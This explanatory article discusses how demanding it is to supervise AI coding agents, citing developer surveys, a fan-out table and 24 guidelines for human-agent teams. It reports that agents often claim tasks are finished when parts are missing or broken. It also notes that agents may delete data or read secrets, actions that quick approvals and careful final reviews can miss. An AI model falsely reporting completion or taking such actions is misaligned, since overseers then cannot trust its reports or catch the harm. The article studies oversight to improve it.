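Agents can reduce a person's work and still be demanding to supervise. In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 83% agreed that agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half reported both. Tracking changes across files, sessions or agents was very or extremely demanding for 58%, although this question does not separate the effect of several agents from that of many files.

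Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks also tended to say that agents had made their work less satisfying (correlation 0.34). The respondents were volunteers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and an online research platform, so the results may not apply to developers in general.

### Better agents and slower reviews

As agents improve, they can work for longer without help, which raises fan-out. But how much work one person can supervise also depends on how long the work takes to review. The table assumes that the person spends all their time on reviews.

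| Unattended work | Review | Fan-out | Agent work reviewed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 | 4 hours |
| 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 13 | 12 hours |
| 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 | 4 hours |
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 3 | 2 hours |

If an agent works three times as long and the review still takes 5 minutes, one person can supervise 13 agents. If the review also takes three times as long, the person can supervise only as many agents as before. If it takes six times as long, perhaps because the changes are spread over many files, the person can supervise fewer.

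In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 55% found large changes or changes to several files difficult to review, and 69% agreed that checking code line by line could not keep up with what agents produce.

People may also check less along the way when agents work unattended for longer. Coding agents often ask for permission before they delete data, read secret files or take other actions whose effects may not appear in the finished code. Developers who gave agents more freedom were more likely to approve these requests without looking closely. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. A careful final review could therefore miss some of the harm an agent has done.

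Better agents could also take up less of a person's attention by needing fewer reviews. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review in 39.2% of cases and the other in 29.6%. If each review took the same time, a person could cover about a third more cases with the second system. It may have needed fewer reviews because it was better at identifying the cases where it might be wrong.

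*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes supervision as deciding which agents to scrutinize, with rules for when an agent should ask a person to step in. This makes better use of the person's limited attention, but only if the agents raise the right problems. An agent that confidently reports a faulty result as finished would not prompt a closer look. In the survey, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

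Some developers have other agents do part of the reviewing. One developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) had models from different companies check each other's work because each model had its own blind spots. Others checked the work themselves after agents had reviewed it several times.

Developers also kept some reviews for themselves to understand the work. Someone who hands over every review may be able to run more agents at first, but later find it harder to judge or redirect them. Fan-out reflects the time saved by handing over reviews, but it doesn't measure this loss of understanding.

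### Guidelines for human-agent teams

Organisations that want to use more agents have little tested advice on how to design the team. *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) gives 24 guidelines for agents, the people who work with them, team designers and organisations. The researchers began with a workshop of 15 experts, then extracted 481 recommendations from 93 papers on people working with language models. They combined these into 27 guidelines, then consulted 10 more experts and revised the list down to 24.

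None of the guidelines sets a maximum number of agents, but several address problems that could grow with the team:

- **Team structure:** designers should make agents modular, so that they can rearrange the team.
- **Abilities:** teammates should tell each other about their capabilities and limitations.
- **Initiative:** agents should act on their own initiative in a way that suits how the team works.
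- **Awareness:** the team should be able to see what is happening while agents work.
- **Correction:** the team should redirect agents that stray from its goals.

Knowing what an agent can do and when it will act unprompted should make it more predictable. But the guideline on awareness could backfire if every agent reports every step, since people already struggle to read one agent's record. A workshop participant warned against giving an explanation "for every click".

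The experts also worried that explanations could make people rely on agents too much, so Yurrita and colleagues replaced the advice to "provide explanations" for checking results with advice to provide information. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed a rise in misplaced confidence, which suggests that this concern was justified, although changing the word alone will not prevent the problem.

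The evidence for the guidelines comes from expert opinion and research that mostly predates teams of language-model agents. In the final stage, each expert read about a failure involving a person and one agent, such as a coding or travel assistant, and suggested how the guidelines could have prevented it. The experts also rated how clear and relevant the guidelines were, and generally found them relevant to workplaces but less so to customers using a travel assistant.

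All 25 experts worked at academic institutions, and nobody tested the guidelines in a working team. A trial could give some teams the guidelines and others their usual instructions. Half of the teams in each group would have one agent, and the other half would have three. If the guidelines make larger teams easier to follow, they should improve ratings of predictability more with three agents than with one, and people should also catch more of the agents' errors.
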